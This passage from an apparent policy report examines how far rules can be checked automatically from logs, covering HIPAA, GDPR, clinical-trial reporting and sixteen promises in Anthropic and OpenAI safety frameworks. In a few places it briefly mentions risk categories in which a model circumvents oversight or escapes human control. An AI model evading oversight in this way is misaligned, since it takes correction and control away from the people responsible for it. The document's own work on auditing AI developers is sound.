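Many rules mix conditions that a program can check with others that it can't. Garg and colleagues developed their method for such rules, using the US health privacy law HIPAA as their example. They make the same distinction, between objective and subjective predicates. For a given log, each predicate is true, false or unknown.

A predicate can be unknown for several reasons. It may require judgment, like "the safeguards are sufficient". It may concern the future, like the evaluation due in September. The information, like the role of employee 118, may be in another system. Or the log may be missing some past events.

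All the breaches found in the invented log depend on missing entries: no approval before 09:00, no evaluation or approval of B, and no evaluation between 10 March and 14 June. If the company may have left an approval or an evaluation unrecorded, the order and deadline verdicts change from *broken* to *undetermined*, although the rule that the log itself must contain these entries is still broken. Garg and colleagues make the same point about their own method, which would report false violations if it treated an incomplete log as complete. A breach shown by an entry the log does contain, such as a released checkpoint scoring 60% against a limit of 50%, would remain a breach whatever other entries were missing.

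Their algorithm, called reduce, takes a log *L* and a rule *φ* and produces a residual *ψ*:

$$\text{reduce}(L, \varphi) = \psi$$

It replaces each predicate with "true" or "false" if the log shows which it is, and leaves the unknown ones as they are. Simple rules of logic then shorten the result. "True and *p*" and "false or *p*" both become *p*, "false and *p*" becomes false, and "true or *p*" becomes true.

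Take the rule "deploy only if evaluated, approved and sufficiently safeguarded", and suppose that the invented log continues. The company evaluated checkpoint C on 14 June, approves it on 18 June and deploys it on 25 June. The algorithm first finds the deployments in the log and writes out the requirement for each one. For C it is

$$\text{evaluated}(C) \land \text{approved}(C) \land \text{sufficient}(C)$$

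where ∧ means "and". The log settles the first two conditions, which leaves

$$\text{true} \land \text{true} \land \text{sufficient}(C) \;\rightarrow\; \text{sufficient}(C)$$

The residual contains only the question of whether C's safeguards are sufficient. The program returns *undetermined* for this deployment, but a human reviewer no longer needs to check the dates and approvals.

For checkpoint B the calculation ends differently. If the log is complete and the rule requires entries for the same hash, B was neither evaluated nor approved before its release:

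$$\text{false} \land \text{false} \land \text{sufficient}(B) \;\rightarrow\; \text{false}$$

The company broke the rule, and nobody has to judge B's safeguards to establish that. A log can therefore show a definite breach even when one of the rule's conditions is subjective. Confirming compliance requires a human to judge that condition, unless it is only one of several alternatives and the log satisfies another.

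The clause about similar models works in the same way. Suppose that the evaluation requirement for B is met if the company evaluated either B itself or A, provided that A is substantially similar. With ∨ for "or", the algorithm gives

$$\text{false} \lor (\text{true} \land \text{similar}(A,B)) \;\rightarrow\; \text{similar}(A,B)$$

The reviewer has to compare two identified checkpoints, which is a much narrower task than deciding whether the company evaluated its models properly.

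Garg and colleagues work through a longer example, in which a patient may request her medical record and the records department must send it as soon as feasible and within 30 days. Alice makes a request on day 3, and Bob, who works in the department, sends her a message on day 11. The program can establish that Bob had the right role and met the deadline. A human must still decide whether the message contained Alice's record, whether it was infeasible to reply on day 3, and whether it was still infeasible on day 7. Only those two days need checking because the log has no entries for any other time between the request and the reply.

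They prove that the algorithm always finishes, that the residual contains only predicates the log leaves unknown, and that the residual is equivalent to the original rule for the log and any extension of it. So the deployment complied with the whole rule if and only if the reviewer finds C's safeguards sufficient. To make sure the algorithm finishes, they restrict how a rule can use "every" and "some". A rule can use "for every deployment in the log", because a program can list the deployments, but not "for every model with sufficient safeguards", because a program can't list those models.

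The monitor can run the algorithm again on the residual when new entries arrive or a reviewer has answered a question. The proof assumes that the log only gains information, so an unknown predicate may become true or false, but a true one never becomes false. An append-only log preserves old entries, but the company can still add a later entry recording that the evaluation of 14 June used a faulty test. By then, the algorithm has removed "evaluated(C)" from the residual, so the monitor would have to start again from the original rule.

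## How much of other rulebooks has proved testable from records?

Researchers have tried to test parts of at least three large rulebooks from records: the US health privacy law HIPAA, the EU's GDPR, and a US law on publishing the results of clinical trials. Programs could often check whether and when someone had taken a required action, but people still had to judge whether its content was good enough. For clinical trials, it has also been hard to tell from public data which trials the law covers.

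### HIPAA: an estimate on paper

Garg and colleagues estimated how much of HIPAA their algorithm could settle, using a translation into logic of all 84 clauses on sending patients' information between parties. The translation contains 881 atoms, which are single conditions such as "the recipient is the patient's doctor." About two thirds of the atoms (578) are subjective.

Some of the subjective atoms depend on what somebody believed. For example, a hospital may send a patient's information to the police if it believes the patient's death was suspicious. Others concern whether the purpose of a message counts as treatment. In Alice's request for her record, they concern what a message contains and whether an earlier reply was feasible.

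Garg and colleagues think a program could also decide 402 of the subjective atoms if organisations made some modest changes, such as standardising message formats. Senders might then label each message with the patient's name, the kind of information and the purpose. That would leave 176 subjective atoms, a fifth of the total. On this assumption, the clauses divide as follows (the eight in the fourth row are the remainder after the paper's other figures):

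| Share of a clause's atoms that a program could decide | Clauses |
|---|---|
| All | 17 |
| At least 80%, but not all | 24 |
| At least 50%, but under 80% | 29 |
| Some, but under 50% | 8 |
| None | 6 |

These numbers are the researchers' estimates. They didn't run the algorithm on a hospital's log, and they had no data on how often each clause applies, so a real hospital might deal mostly with the easy clauses or mostly with the hard ones. The percentages also weight every atom equally, so a clause with nine objective atoms and one subjective atom counts as 90% automatic, even if compliance usually depends on the subjective one.

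Much of the estimate depends on labels that a program can read but that, as Garg and colleagues acknowledge, may not describe the message accurately. If a clerk labels a marketing letter "treatment", the program will accept the label. With a standardised format, the sender therefore answers some subjective questions in advance, which removes them from the audit.

### GDPR: seven articles and one real log

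Arfelt and colleagues went further and ran their formulas on a real log. They began by sorting the GDPR's 99 articles. Counting the articles in their lists gives these totals:

| Group | Articles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Legal framework, irrelevant to one organisation's compliance | 47 | Supervisory authorities, penalties |
| Duties unrelated to the actions of a data system | 33 | Appointing a data protection officer, reporting a data breach |
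| Duties that need interpretation | 10 | Transparency about people's rights, consent by children |
| Duties formalised at least in part | 8 | Consent, access to data, erasure |

The remaining article, on especially sensitive data, appears in none of the lists.

Even some of the formalised duties could not be tested. For example, Article 5 limits how long an organisation may keep personal data but sets no deadline. Its limit on how much data an organisation may collect also has no deadline, and is hard to write as a formula. The obvious formula would require an organisation to use everything it collects, but an airline may have good reason to collect an emergency contact it never uses. The remaining testable rules came from seven articles.

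The number is as low as seven partly because the researchers wanted to automate checks on frequent actions. They left out the 33 articles on organisational duties partly because an organisation rarely performs them. A program could test some of these duties, such as appointing a data protection officer, if someone logged them. An AI developer's release decisions are also infrequent, so automating checks on them would save less labour but would still be possible.

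The log came from the grant-giving foundation mentioned earlier, the Dreyer Foundation, which supports the legal and architectural professions. It covered 12,151 events in 587 grant applications between December 2013 and June 2015. MonPoly, the monitoring program described earlier, processed it almost instantly and found 17 violations:

- In seven cases, the foundation received an applicant's account number before it had approved the application, so it had no legal ground for processing the number.
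- In one case, it paid out a grant although the log contained neither an approval nor a rejection.
- In eight cases, an applicant withdrew shortly after applying, but the foundation never deleted the application.
- In one case, the log recorded the last payment after it had recorded the whole application as complete.

The first eight cases broke the rule on lawful processing and the other nine broke the rules on erasure. They range in seriousness from logging a payment late to having no process for deleting withdrawn applications. The foundation had not broken the GDPR itself, though, because it came into force in May 2018, almost three years after the log ends.

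Arfelt and colleagues say there were no false positives, since even a trivial mistake violates the letter of the law. But the payment with no recorded approval may be a false positive, if the foundation approved the grant and failed to log it.

The results also depend on the researchers' hand-made table for converting the foundation's entries into legal actions. They counted the entry "Complete" as deletion of the applicant's data because the foundation no longer had any reason to keep the data. The foundation should therefore have deleted it, but the entry doesn't show that it did. If the foundation had kept every completed application, MonPoly would not have detected it. The log also had no entries for testing compliance with the right of access or the duty to tell other organisations to delete data shared with them.

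### From checking a log to controlling the software

One way to avoid this conversion is to build the legal actions into the software. In *Enforcing the GDPR*, Hublet and colleagues describe a system that tags each piece of personal data when a user enters it and follows the tag wherever the data go. The system can then block a use that lacks consent or carry out a deletion a user has requested. They tested it on three web applications they had built: a microblogging site, a conference management system and a health record manager. The system slowed the applications modestly and took little extra development work.

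This approach has limits too. Developers have to write the application in a special programming language. An application can also claim a legal ground for using data without consent, and the system records the claim without checking whether it is valid.

It is also hard to tell whether a set of formulas represents the law correctly. In *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification*, Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić (2024) examined part of DAPRECO, which they consider the most comprehensive translation of the GDPR into logic. Its creators claim that its more than 900 formulas cover most of the regulation. That would be far more than seven articles, but a formula can express a duty even if no log contains the facts needed to test it.

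Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić note that legal experts had helped validate only a small portion of DAPRECO's formulas, in which they found several inaccuracies. Their own work came out of a master's thesis and involved no legal experts, so their corrections have a similar weakness.

Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić propose four requirements for translating law into formulas. A program must be able to enforce the formulas. The software they govern must be able to report the relevant actions and, where necessary, block or carry them out. The formulas must reflect an acceptable interpretation of the law. Both lawyers and engineers must be able to understand them. Only the first requirement can be checked automatically. Engineers have monitored several million log entries from a computing platform against complex technical rules, but the three researchers knew of no study on that scale for legal rules.

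### Clinical trials: dates that anyone can check

The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 (FDAAA) is the closest of the three examples to a public safety-decision log. It requires the sponsors of certain clinical trials to submit their results to ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register, within a year of the primary completion date, which is when the last participant is assessed for the trial's main outcomes. The register lists these dates and shows which trials have results, so outsiders can tell which results are late.

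Researchers at the University of Oxford do this on a website called the FDAAA TrialsTracker. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *About the FDAAA Compliance Tracker* explains the method, which works roughly like this:

1. Determine from the register whether the law covers the trial.
2. Add one year to the primary completion date. If that date is missing, use the date on which the whole trial ended.
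3. If the sponsor has a certificate allowing a delay, assume that it lasts for the maximum of two more years.
4. Check whether the sponsor has submitted results, including any that the register has not yet posted.
5. Wait another 30 days before calling the trial overdue, in case the register is slow to update.

A program can do all of this, but the first step was unreliable for years because people disagreed about which trials the law covered. A regulation that took effect in January 2017 tied the criteria for coverage to specific fields in the register. Earlier compliance studies had counted some exempt trials.

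For *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, published in *The Lancet*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre downloaded the whole register in September 2019. Of its 316,342 trials, 4,209 were legally due to have reported results. Sponsors had submitted results on time for 40.9% of these, and on time or late for 63.8%, which left 1,523 trials with no results. The US government had the lowest on-time rate of any type of sponsor, at 31.4%. The overall rate had not improved since July 2018. CenterWatch's *FDA Has Long Way to Go to Correct Trial Reporting Noncompliance* reports a later Oxford count, in which 39.5% of 8,863 due trials had complied.

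DeVito and colleagues gave sponsors the benefit of the doubt. If missing or inconsistent data made it unclear whether a trial was due, they left it out. If a completion date lacked the day of the month, they assumed the latest possible day.

The law also makes it harder for sponsors to dispute a finding by saying that their entry was wrong. Sponsors must keep their entries accurate, and they are bound by what the register contains even if it is out of date. A sponsor that forgets to correct a completion date can therefore break the law by appearing to be late.

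### Two counts and very few penalties

More recent figures show that it can still be hard to tell which trials the law covers. The FDA (2026), the US medicines regulator, found no results for 29.6% of the trials that were "highly likely" to be covered and past their deadline. In *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities over missing clinical trial* (2026), the campaign group TranspariMED contrasts this with an estimate of 21.5% from a widely used independent tracker, presumably the Oxford one. The equivalent figure in the 2019 study was 36%.

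TranspariMED blames the gap between the two estimates on a badly written law, which forces the FDA to examine each trial's files to find out whether it is covered. Outsiders can't do this because some of the relevant information is commercially confidential. According to the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science, ClinicalTrials.gov has information on which trials are covered but doesn't publish it.

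On 30 March 2026 the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers connected with over 3,000 trials that appeared to lack required results. It chose them through an automated search and left them to check whether they had broken the law. The FDA could rely on the search because it needs less certainty about a violation to send a reminder than to impose a fine.

The FDA had done little with the public evidence of breaches until then. It can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for each trial. European Pharmaceutical Review's *Less than half of US clinical trials comply with reporting regulations* cites an estimate that strict enforcement could have raised over $4 billion by the end of September 2019. But TranspariMED reports that the FDA had not imposed any fines as of May 2026. McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data* counts 232 preliminary notices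 and only eight formal notices of noncompliance since 2013. That count may now be out of date. Russo's *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (2026) reports that the FDA sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October.

The FDA also rejected a petition asking it to impose fines, but it began publishing its preliminary notices, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

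Sponsors usually responded quickly when the FDA contacted them individually. CenterWatch's *FDA should get far more aggressive about clinical trial reporting, study says* describes a study of 58 preliminary notices, after which sponsors took a median of three weeks to post their results. TranspariMED reports that the biotech company Acceleron received the first formal notice in April 2021, for a trial nearly three years overdue, and submitted the results the next day. The FDA chose whom to warn, so these sponsors may not be typical. Still, the cases suggest that a public list of overdue results achieves much more when a regulator acts on it.

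### What people still have to read

The TrialsTracker and the *Lancet* study test whether and when results were added to the register, but not how good the results are. A sponsor might report on time but leave out an important outcome, or a journal article might present a different outcome from the one the researchers planned to measure. The Bennett Institute says journals often permit this kind of misreporting.

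In the COMPare project, people had to read published papers to detect such switched outcomes. For example, a trial's plan might name pain after six weeks as the main outcome, while the paper emphasises mobility after twelve. Nobody could detect that change from the paper's publication date. Someone has to compare the plan with the paper and decide whether they describe the same measurement, which can be difficult if the wording is vague.

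Arfelt and colleagues recommend a similar division of labour for the GDPR. When a customer asks for their data, a program can check whether the company replied within 30 days, but a person has to check whether the reply contained what the law requires. If the company handles thousands of requests in the same way, an auditor can examine its procedure and a sample of replies, while the program checks that every customer received a reply.

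None of these studies came close to ZLint's coverage of 95% of the certificate-related clauses in one of its rulebooks. The percentages are not directly comparable, because ZLint's figure counts clauses, the HIPAA estimate counts atoms within clauses, and the clinical trial figures measure how often sponsors complied with a single duty. ZLint also had access to the certificates themselves, whereas the GDPR log recorded that the foundation had reviewed an application but did not include the application or the review.

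Sampling would help less with an AI developer's risk assessments than it does with customer requests. A developer releases relatively few frontier models, and their risks can differ, so a reviewer who found one assessment adequate would still have to read the others.

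## Which promises in developers' frameworks can be tested from a log?

Sixteen promises from current Anthropic and OpenAI frameworks give a first idea of how much a program could test. For six of them, a program with a complete log could fully determine whether the company kept the promise. All six concern documents, such as when the company publishes a report or who approves it, and none limits when the company may train or release a model.

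### The texts in force

Version 3.4 is the latest version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy found in searches up to November 2026, and the fifth since the company rewrote the policy in February. The sample does not include Anthropic's other framework, the Frontier Compliance Framework.

OpenAI also has two frameworks. The older one, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), was last updated on 15 April 2025 and tracks three areas of dangerous capability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising it, but searches up to November found no new text. OpenAI was still applying the framework on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model Astra had reached the framework's Critical threshold for cyberattack capability.

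OpenAI's newer text, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets its legal duties, including those under California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May and said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

The sixteen clauses come from version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy and from the Frontier Governance Framework. None come from the frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, where the share of clauses that can be tested from a log could be different.

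### Which sentences are promises?

Anyone turning a clause into a test must first decide whether it binds the company. Anthropic's policy has a table of capability thresholds, with one column for the company's own plans and another for its recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations use demanding language, for example that a developer should make "a strong argument" that its AI systems will not carry out certain kinds of sabotage. But Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally, so a monitor that treated them as promises would report breaches of rules the company never adopted.

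OpenAI often says that it "may" do something, such as ask outside experts for advice or run lighter evaluations between full assessments. A log can't show a breach of either statement, because the company is free to do neither.

Other sentences in OpenAI's framework only describe what the company does, such as running evaluations before deployment. These count as promises in the sample because SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its published framework, and OpenAI uses this document as that framework.

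### Sixteen clauses

The tables use the five kinds of rule introduced earlier. The last column lists the residual, and "Nothing" there marks a fully testable clause.

These ten clauses are from Anthropic's policy. "The Trust" is the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

| Promise | Kind | Predicate | Entries needed | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a Risk Report every three to six months | Deadline | Each report appears within six months of the one before | Report filed | Nothing |
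| Describe the models as of a coverage date at most 30 days before publication | Numerical limit | The two dates are no more than 30 days apart | Report filed | Nothing |
| Cover all publicly deployed models and certain internal ones | Presence | The report lists every checkpoint that the public could use on the coverage date | External and internal deployments, withdrawals, list of models in the report | Which internal models the report has to include |
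| Publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those already analysed | Deadline | The analysis appears within 30 days of the determination | Risk finding, report filed | Nothing |
| Have the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report | Role | The holders of both posts approved the report before publication | Approval, report filed, dated record of roles | Nothing |
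| Promptly share the decision, the report and internal feedback with the board and the Trust | Presence | Both bodies received all three after the approval | Approval, report filed | Whether the company acted promptly |
| Share the unredacted report with at least 200 employees | Numerical limit | At least 200 different people had access | List of people with access | By when they needed access |
| Complete an external review if a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted" | Presence | An outside reviewer received the report on time | Risk finding, report filed | Whether the report is significantly redacted, and whether the review is complete |
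| Publish a new version of the policy on or before the date it takes effect | Order | Publication of the text is dated no later than its effective date | Framework version adopted, report filed | Nothing |
| Put significant effort into investigating the case for risk | None of the five | None | None | Everything |

The other six are from OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework.

| Promise | Kind | Predicate | Entries needed | Residual |
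|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run a suite of evaluations before deployment | Order | An evaluation of the model is dated before its deployment | Evaluation completed, internal and external deployments | What counts as deployment, and whether the tests form an adequate suite |
| Review the risk tiers for each category of risk when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk | Presence | The log holds a finding that names a tier for each category | Risk finding, approval | Whether the safety margins are appropriate, and how to treat a category without tiers |
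| Don't deploy a model with unacceptable remaining risk unless further safeguards reduce it sufficiently | Limit without a number | None | External deployment | Everything |
| Decide every six months whether to update the report on each of the most capable models | Deadline | Decisions about each model are at most six months apart | Dated decision for each model | Which models are the most capable |
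| Assess the framework at least once every 12 months | Deadline | Each assessment ends within 12 months of the starting date or of the one before | Date of each completed assessment | Nothing |
| Publish a changelog within 30 days of a material update to the framework | Deadline | The changelog appears within 30 days of the new version | Framework version adopted, report filed | Whether the update is material |

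The eight entry types proposed earlier cover most of these tests. The log would also have to record when the company withdraws a model, who has access to a report, and when the company decides to leave a report unchanged.

### How the clauses divide

The coding assumes that the log is complete and accurate and the monitor can look up who held each post. A clause is fully testable if a program could return either *kept* or *broken* without human help. It is partly testable if a program could settle only some of its conditions, or could confirm compliance but never prove a breach. It is not testable if everything beyond a basic fact, such as whether a deployment took place, needs judgment.

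| Framework | Fully testable | Partly testable | Not testable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 6 (38%) | 8 (50%) | 2 (13%) |

Two of these codings are debatable. The promise to share reports with at least 200 employees has no deadline. A program can confirm that 200 people have had access, but if only 150 have, the company may still add the other 50. If the clause requires access by the publication date, it is fully testable and the total rises to seven.

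The 30-day period in the promise about internal models starts when Anthropic determines that the risk is significantly greater. The clause counts as fully testable because a log can record the date of that determination, whether or not the judgment is correct. A stricter coder might object that the company can postpone the deadline by postponing the determination, and so reduce the total of fully testable clauses to five.

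The proportions apply only to these sixteen clauses. The selection deliberately includes evaluations, reporting intervals, sign-offs, board notices and changelogs, so it is far more procedural than the documents as a whole. Coding every sentence in the documents would probably produce a much smaller testable share. The clauses also had only one coder. The sample is too small and too selective to show that one company's promises are more testable than the other's.

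Searches up to November 2026 found no published count of testable commitments in safety frameworks to compare with these numbers. The scores by Stelling and colleagues measure how closely frameworks match good risk management, so a framework could set exact dates for everything and still score badly.

Some promises leave much less to human judgment than others. To decide whether Anthropic informed its board "promptly", a reviewer needs little more than two dates and a sense of what is reasonable. OpenAI's risk tiers are harder to check. A program could confirm that the log names a tier for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control, but a person would have to read the evidence to judge whether each tier is right. The framework also lists harmful manipulation as a fourth category, but it describes OpenAI's approach there as exploratory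 and sets out no tiers, so a program that required a tier in all four categories would always report a breach.

OpenAI's six-month promise has a different weakness, because the company commits only to deciding whether to update a report. It need not update the report if, for example, it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. If no such model appears, the plan may have failed or changed, so the log can't show that OpenAI never had one.

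### Where is the rule that approval comes before release?

The simplest requirement to check in a safety-decision log is that a company approve a model before releasing it. Neither text contains this requirement in a form that a program could use.

Anthropic's most precise approval rule applies to Risk Reports, not to individual models. The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties also include approving "relevant model development or deployment decisions", but the policy doesn't define which decisions are relevant or require approval beforehand. If the log showed a release without the officer's approval, a program would have to return *undetermined*, because the release might not have been a relevant decision.

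OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework says that a model whose remaining risk is acceptable "may be approved" for continued development and internal use, and may be deployed. It doesn't specify who gives the approval, so a program can't check whether the right person or committee gave it. The framework refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on deployment governance, so a monitor would need the current text of both documents, one of which OpenAI has been rewriting, to test a single release.

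Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy had more rules about the models themselves. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version defined capability levels and the safeguards for each. The company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. A program couldn't have judged whether the safeguards were adequate, but the policy's testing rules also contained numbers, such as using 1% of compute for elicitation (drawing out a model's full abilities during a test) and keeping a sixfold buffer between current models and the next threshold.

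In October 2024 Anthropic replaced these numbers with more general requirements, because it had found that specific methods can become outdated. Version 3.4 says that the company can't yet specify in much detail, in advance, which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a risk threshold. It sets an interval for reports but not for evaluations. This may be sensible if the science of testing is changing quickly, but it means that the testable promises are now more about paperwork and less about the models.

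### A clause that a program can decide: the interval between reports

Anthropic's promise to publish a Risk Report every three to six months needs only one type of entry. The publication of one report is the trigger, and the publication of the next is the response:

```
report(r) IMPLIES EVENTUALLY(0,6m] EXISTS s. report(s)
```

Here `6m` stands for six calendar months, so each entry would again have to include its due date.

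By "every 3-6 months", Anthropic probably means that it aims for an interval in this range and will take no longer than six months, so the formula leaves out the three-month minimum. Read literally, the phrase would forbid a second report after two months, but it would be odd to call an early report a breach, since it gives readers more information.

Checking an interval rule like this can reveal a real lapse. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that in 2024 it completed a set of evaluations three days after a three-month interval ended. It also says the policy at the time defined the interval ambiguously, so even a rule about dates needs to specify clearly when the interval starts.

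A program can also combine the interval with the 30-day limit on the coverage date. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) refers to the models in Anthropic's August 2026 report as "July 15th models". If 15 July was the coverage date, Anthropic had until 14 August to publish the report. If it published on that day, the next report would be due by 14 February 2027, and its coverage date could be as early as 15 January.

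Suppose Anthropic released a new model to the public on 16 July, one day after the first coverage date. The model would not have to appear in a Risk Report until 14 February, almost seven months after its release. If Anthropic withdrew the model on 14 January, it would have kept both promises even if neither report included the model as a publicly deployed one.

System cards and the separate analyses of significantly more capable models would fill part of this gap. But a *kept* verdict on the two date rules is weak evidence of how quickly readers learn about a particular model.

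The test also doesn't cover the report's contents, so a nearly empty document would pass if Anthropic logged it as a Risk Report.

Anthropic also sets dates in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for improving its safeguards, but these are harder to test. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in the company's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding such weaknesses. The target date was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic reports that it completed the goal on 6 October 2026. A program can check that the reported date is before the target, but not whether the method performs as well as the outsiders, as the goal requires. The policy also says that Roadmap goals are public targets, not hard commitments.

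### A subjective trigger with a testable consequence: external review

Anthropic must have an outside reviewer examine a Risk Report if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. The public version is significantly redacted if it leaves out information that readers need to meaningfully assess whether they agree with the company's conclusions.

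If both conditions hold, Anthropic must send the report to a reviewer within a week of submitting it to the board and the Trust. Treating that submission as one event, a breach looks like this, with `v` for the reviewer:

```
submit(r) AND covers(r,c) AND highly_capable(c)
          AND significantly_redacted(r)
          AND NOT (ONCE EXISTS v. send(r,v))
          AND NOT (EVENTUALLY[0,7d] EXISTS v. send(r,v))
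```

The two last lines mean that no reviewer received the report before its submission or in the seven days after it.

Suppose that Anthropic submits a report to the board and the Trust on 1 March. The log contains the company's conclusion that a model in the report has crossed the threshold, but by the end of 8 March no reviewer has received the report. A program can settle every condition except the redactions, so the method of Garg and colleagues reduces the formula to

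$$\text{significantly\_redacted}(r)$$

If this is true, Anthropic has broken its promise; otherwise it has kept it so far. A reviewer with the public and private versions can focus on that one question.

The log can sometimes also show whether a report was significantly redacted. Under Anthropic's policy, a report counts as significantly redacted if the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust judges it to be so. An entry recording such a judgment would be enough for a verdict of *broken*. Without one, a program can't settle the question, because the policy's wording leaves room for disagreement. Anthropic could argue that no duty arose because none of the four had judged the report significantly redacted, and a critic could reply that the report still met the definition.

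The promise to complete the review is harder to test than the promise to send the report. Anthropic will ask reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days but sets no deadline for completing the review, so no log could prove a breach. The log should also record which sections of the report each reviewer received, because Anthropic may divide the work among reviewers but must share every section with at least one. METR's review, for example, covered the section on automated research.

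In November 2026 it became unclear whether even the first condition was objective. Playtech.ro's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* reports that the company warned in a stock-market filing of 2 November that it might be approaching the threshold. In its review, published on 5 November, METR found it plausible that the July models had already crossed what it called an early warning threshold.

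*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, that it did not consider this model to have met the threshold, although the assessment was uncertain. The next day, the company told the US securities regulator that it had determined the threshold was met. It based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

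As Zinner points out, both statements can be true. The threshold can be met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate and automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase. That finding concerns the company's research as a whole, while the external review clause depends on whether a particular model has crossed the threshold.

In a log, the entry for the 10 November finding would list no checkpoint in the field for the item concerned, while the entry for the 9 November finding would list Mythos 5.2. If the next Risk Report covers Mythos 5.2, a program could reasonably return *undetermined* on whether the report covers a highly capable model. The policy doesn't specify which models, if any, count as highly capable after a finding about the company's overall rate of progress. Anthropic could remove the doubt by logging whether each model in the report is highly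 capable.

Another promise in the policy has the same structure. Anthropic may partly justify going ahead by arguing that its models add little to the risks that other developers' models already pose. If this argument plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the report. A program can look for their approvals, but a person has to judge whether the argument played a major role.

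### A clause that looks testable: evaluation before deployment

OpenAI's promise to evaluate models before deployment resembles the order rule in the invented log:

```
deploy(c) IMPLIES ONCE evaluate(c)
```

Consider an imaginary model with this history:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 June | Employees begin using the model in their work |
| 10 June | Twenty companies get access to a preview |
| 20 June | OpenAI completes its evaluations |
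| 1 July | Anyone can use the model |

OpenAI has kept its promise if deployment means the general release on 1 July, but has broken it if deployment means the preview or the internal use.

The Frontier Governance Framework doesn't settle whether internal use counts as deployment. Its procedures apply to models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight, "in some cases internally", but it doesn't specify which cases. The use by employees on 1 June might therefore count as deployment for the risk that the model could escape human control, but not for the risk that it could help someone build a weapon. The same log could then lead to different verdicts for different categories of risk.

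OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), posted on 18 November, defines deployment more clearly. Internal deployment means that employees use a model for practical work, and external deployment means that it becomes available to people and organisations "more broadly". These definitions cover the event of 1 June, but it is less clear whether they cover the preview, because twenty companies may not be a broad enough group.

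The blog post also describes a stricter rule, that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment and again before external deployment. If the log had an entry for each review, a program could check that each review came before the matching deployment. But the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 doesn't contain this rule, so a monitor couldn't report a departure from it as a breach of the framework.

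"Model" also needs a definition. If OpenAI released a later checkpoint than the one it evaluated, the formula above would return a breach. But the framework is written in terms of models, and it gives a material change in capabilities through further training as a possible reason to update a report. This suggests that OpenAI regards successive checkpoints as one model, at least if the changes are small, and a person would have to judge whether they are.

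The log must also show that OpenAI ran the right evaluations. One cyber test before release would satisfy the formula, but OpenAI promises in its framework to run a suite of tests that indicate whether a model has reached a new risk tier. A stricter formula could require a test for each of the four risk categories. That would require more than the framework does, because OpenAI says it may address harmful manipulation better by monitoring models after deployment than by testing them beforehand.

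Anthropic's promise to analyse significantly more capable models raises similar problems. It applies when the company "publicly" deploys such a model, so it's unclear whether a limited preview counts. The policy doesn't specify how to measure capability or how large a difference is significant. It also gives no number of days for publishing the analysis, whereas the parallel rule for internal models allows 30. If Anthropic released a model on Monday and published the analysis on Thursday, a program would need a rule for whether "when we publicly deploy" means on the same day.

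## Which legal deadlines and filing duties can be tested?

Laws on frontier AI usually set deadlines in exact hours or days, which a program can count. But the count often starts when someone discovers or comes to believe something, and a person has to judge when that happened. Many of the filings are also confidential, so outsiders can't see them.

### The laws and the European code

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same template as California's SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). All three cover developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and put extra duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

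This section uses the wording of the RAISE Act in Assembly bill A9449, which amends it. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that the governor signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as the RAISE Act. The Illinois law doesn't require large developers to publish a framework or hire an auditor until 1 January 2028.

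In Europe, the deadlines are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can sign to show how they comply with the EU's AI Act. Kodama and Chen list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories and note that Meta declined. Since developers may comply with the Act by other means, a signatory that misses one of the Code's deadlines has broken a commitment but not necessarily the law.

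### Reports and frameworks

The table lists deadline tests for the main publishing and filing duties. The state duties come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, receives the Code's filings.

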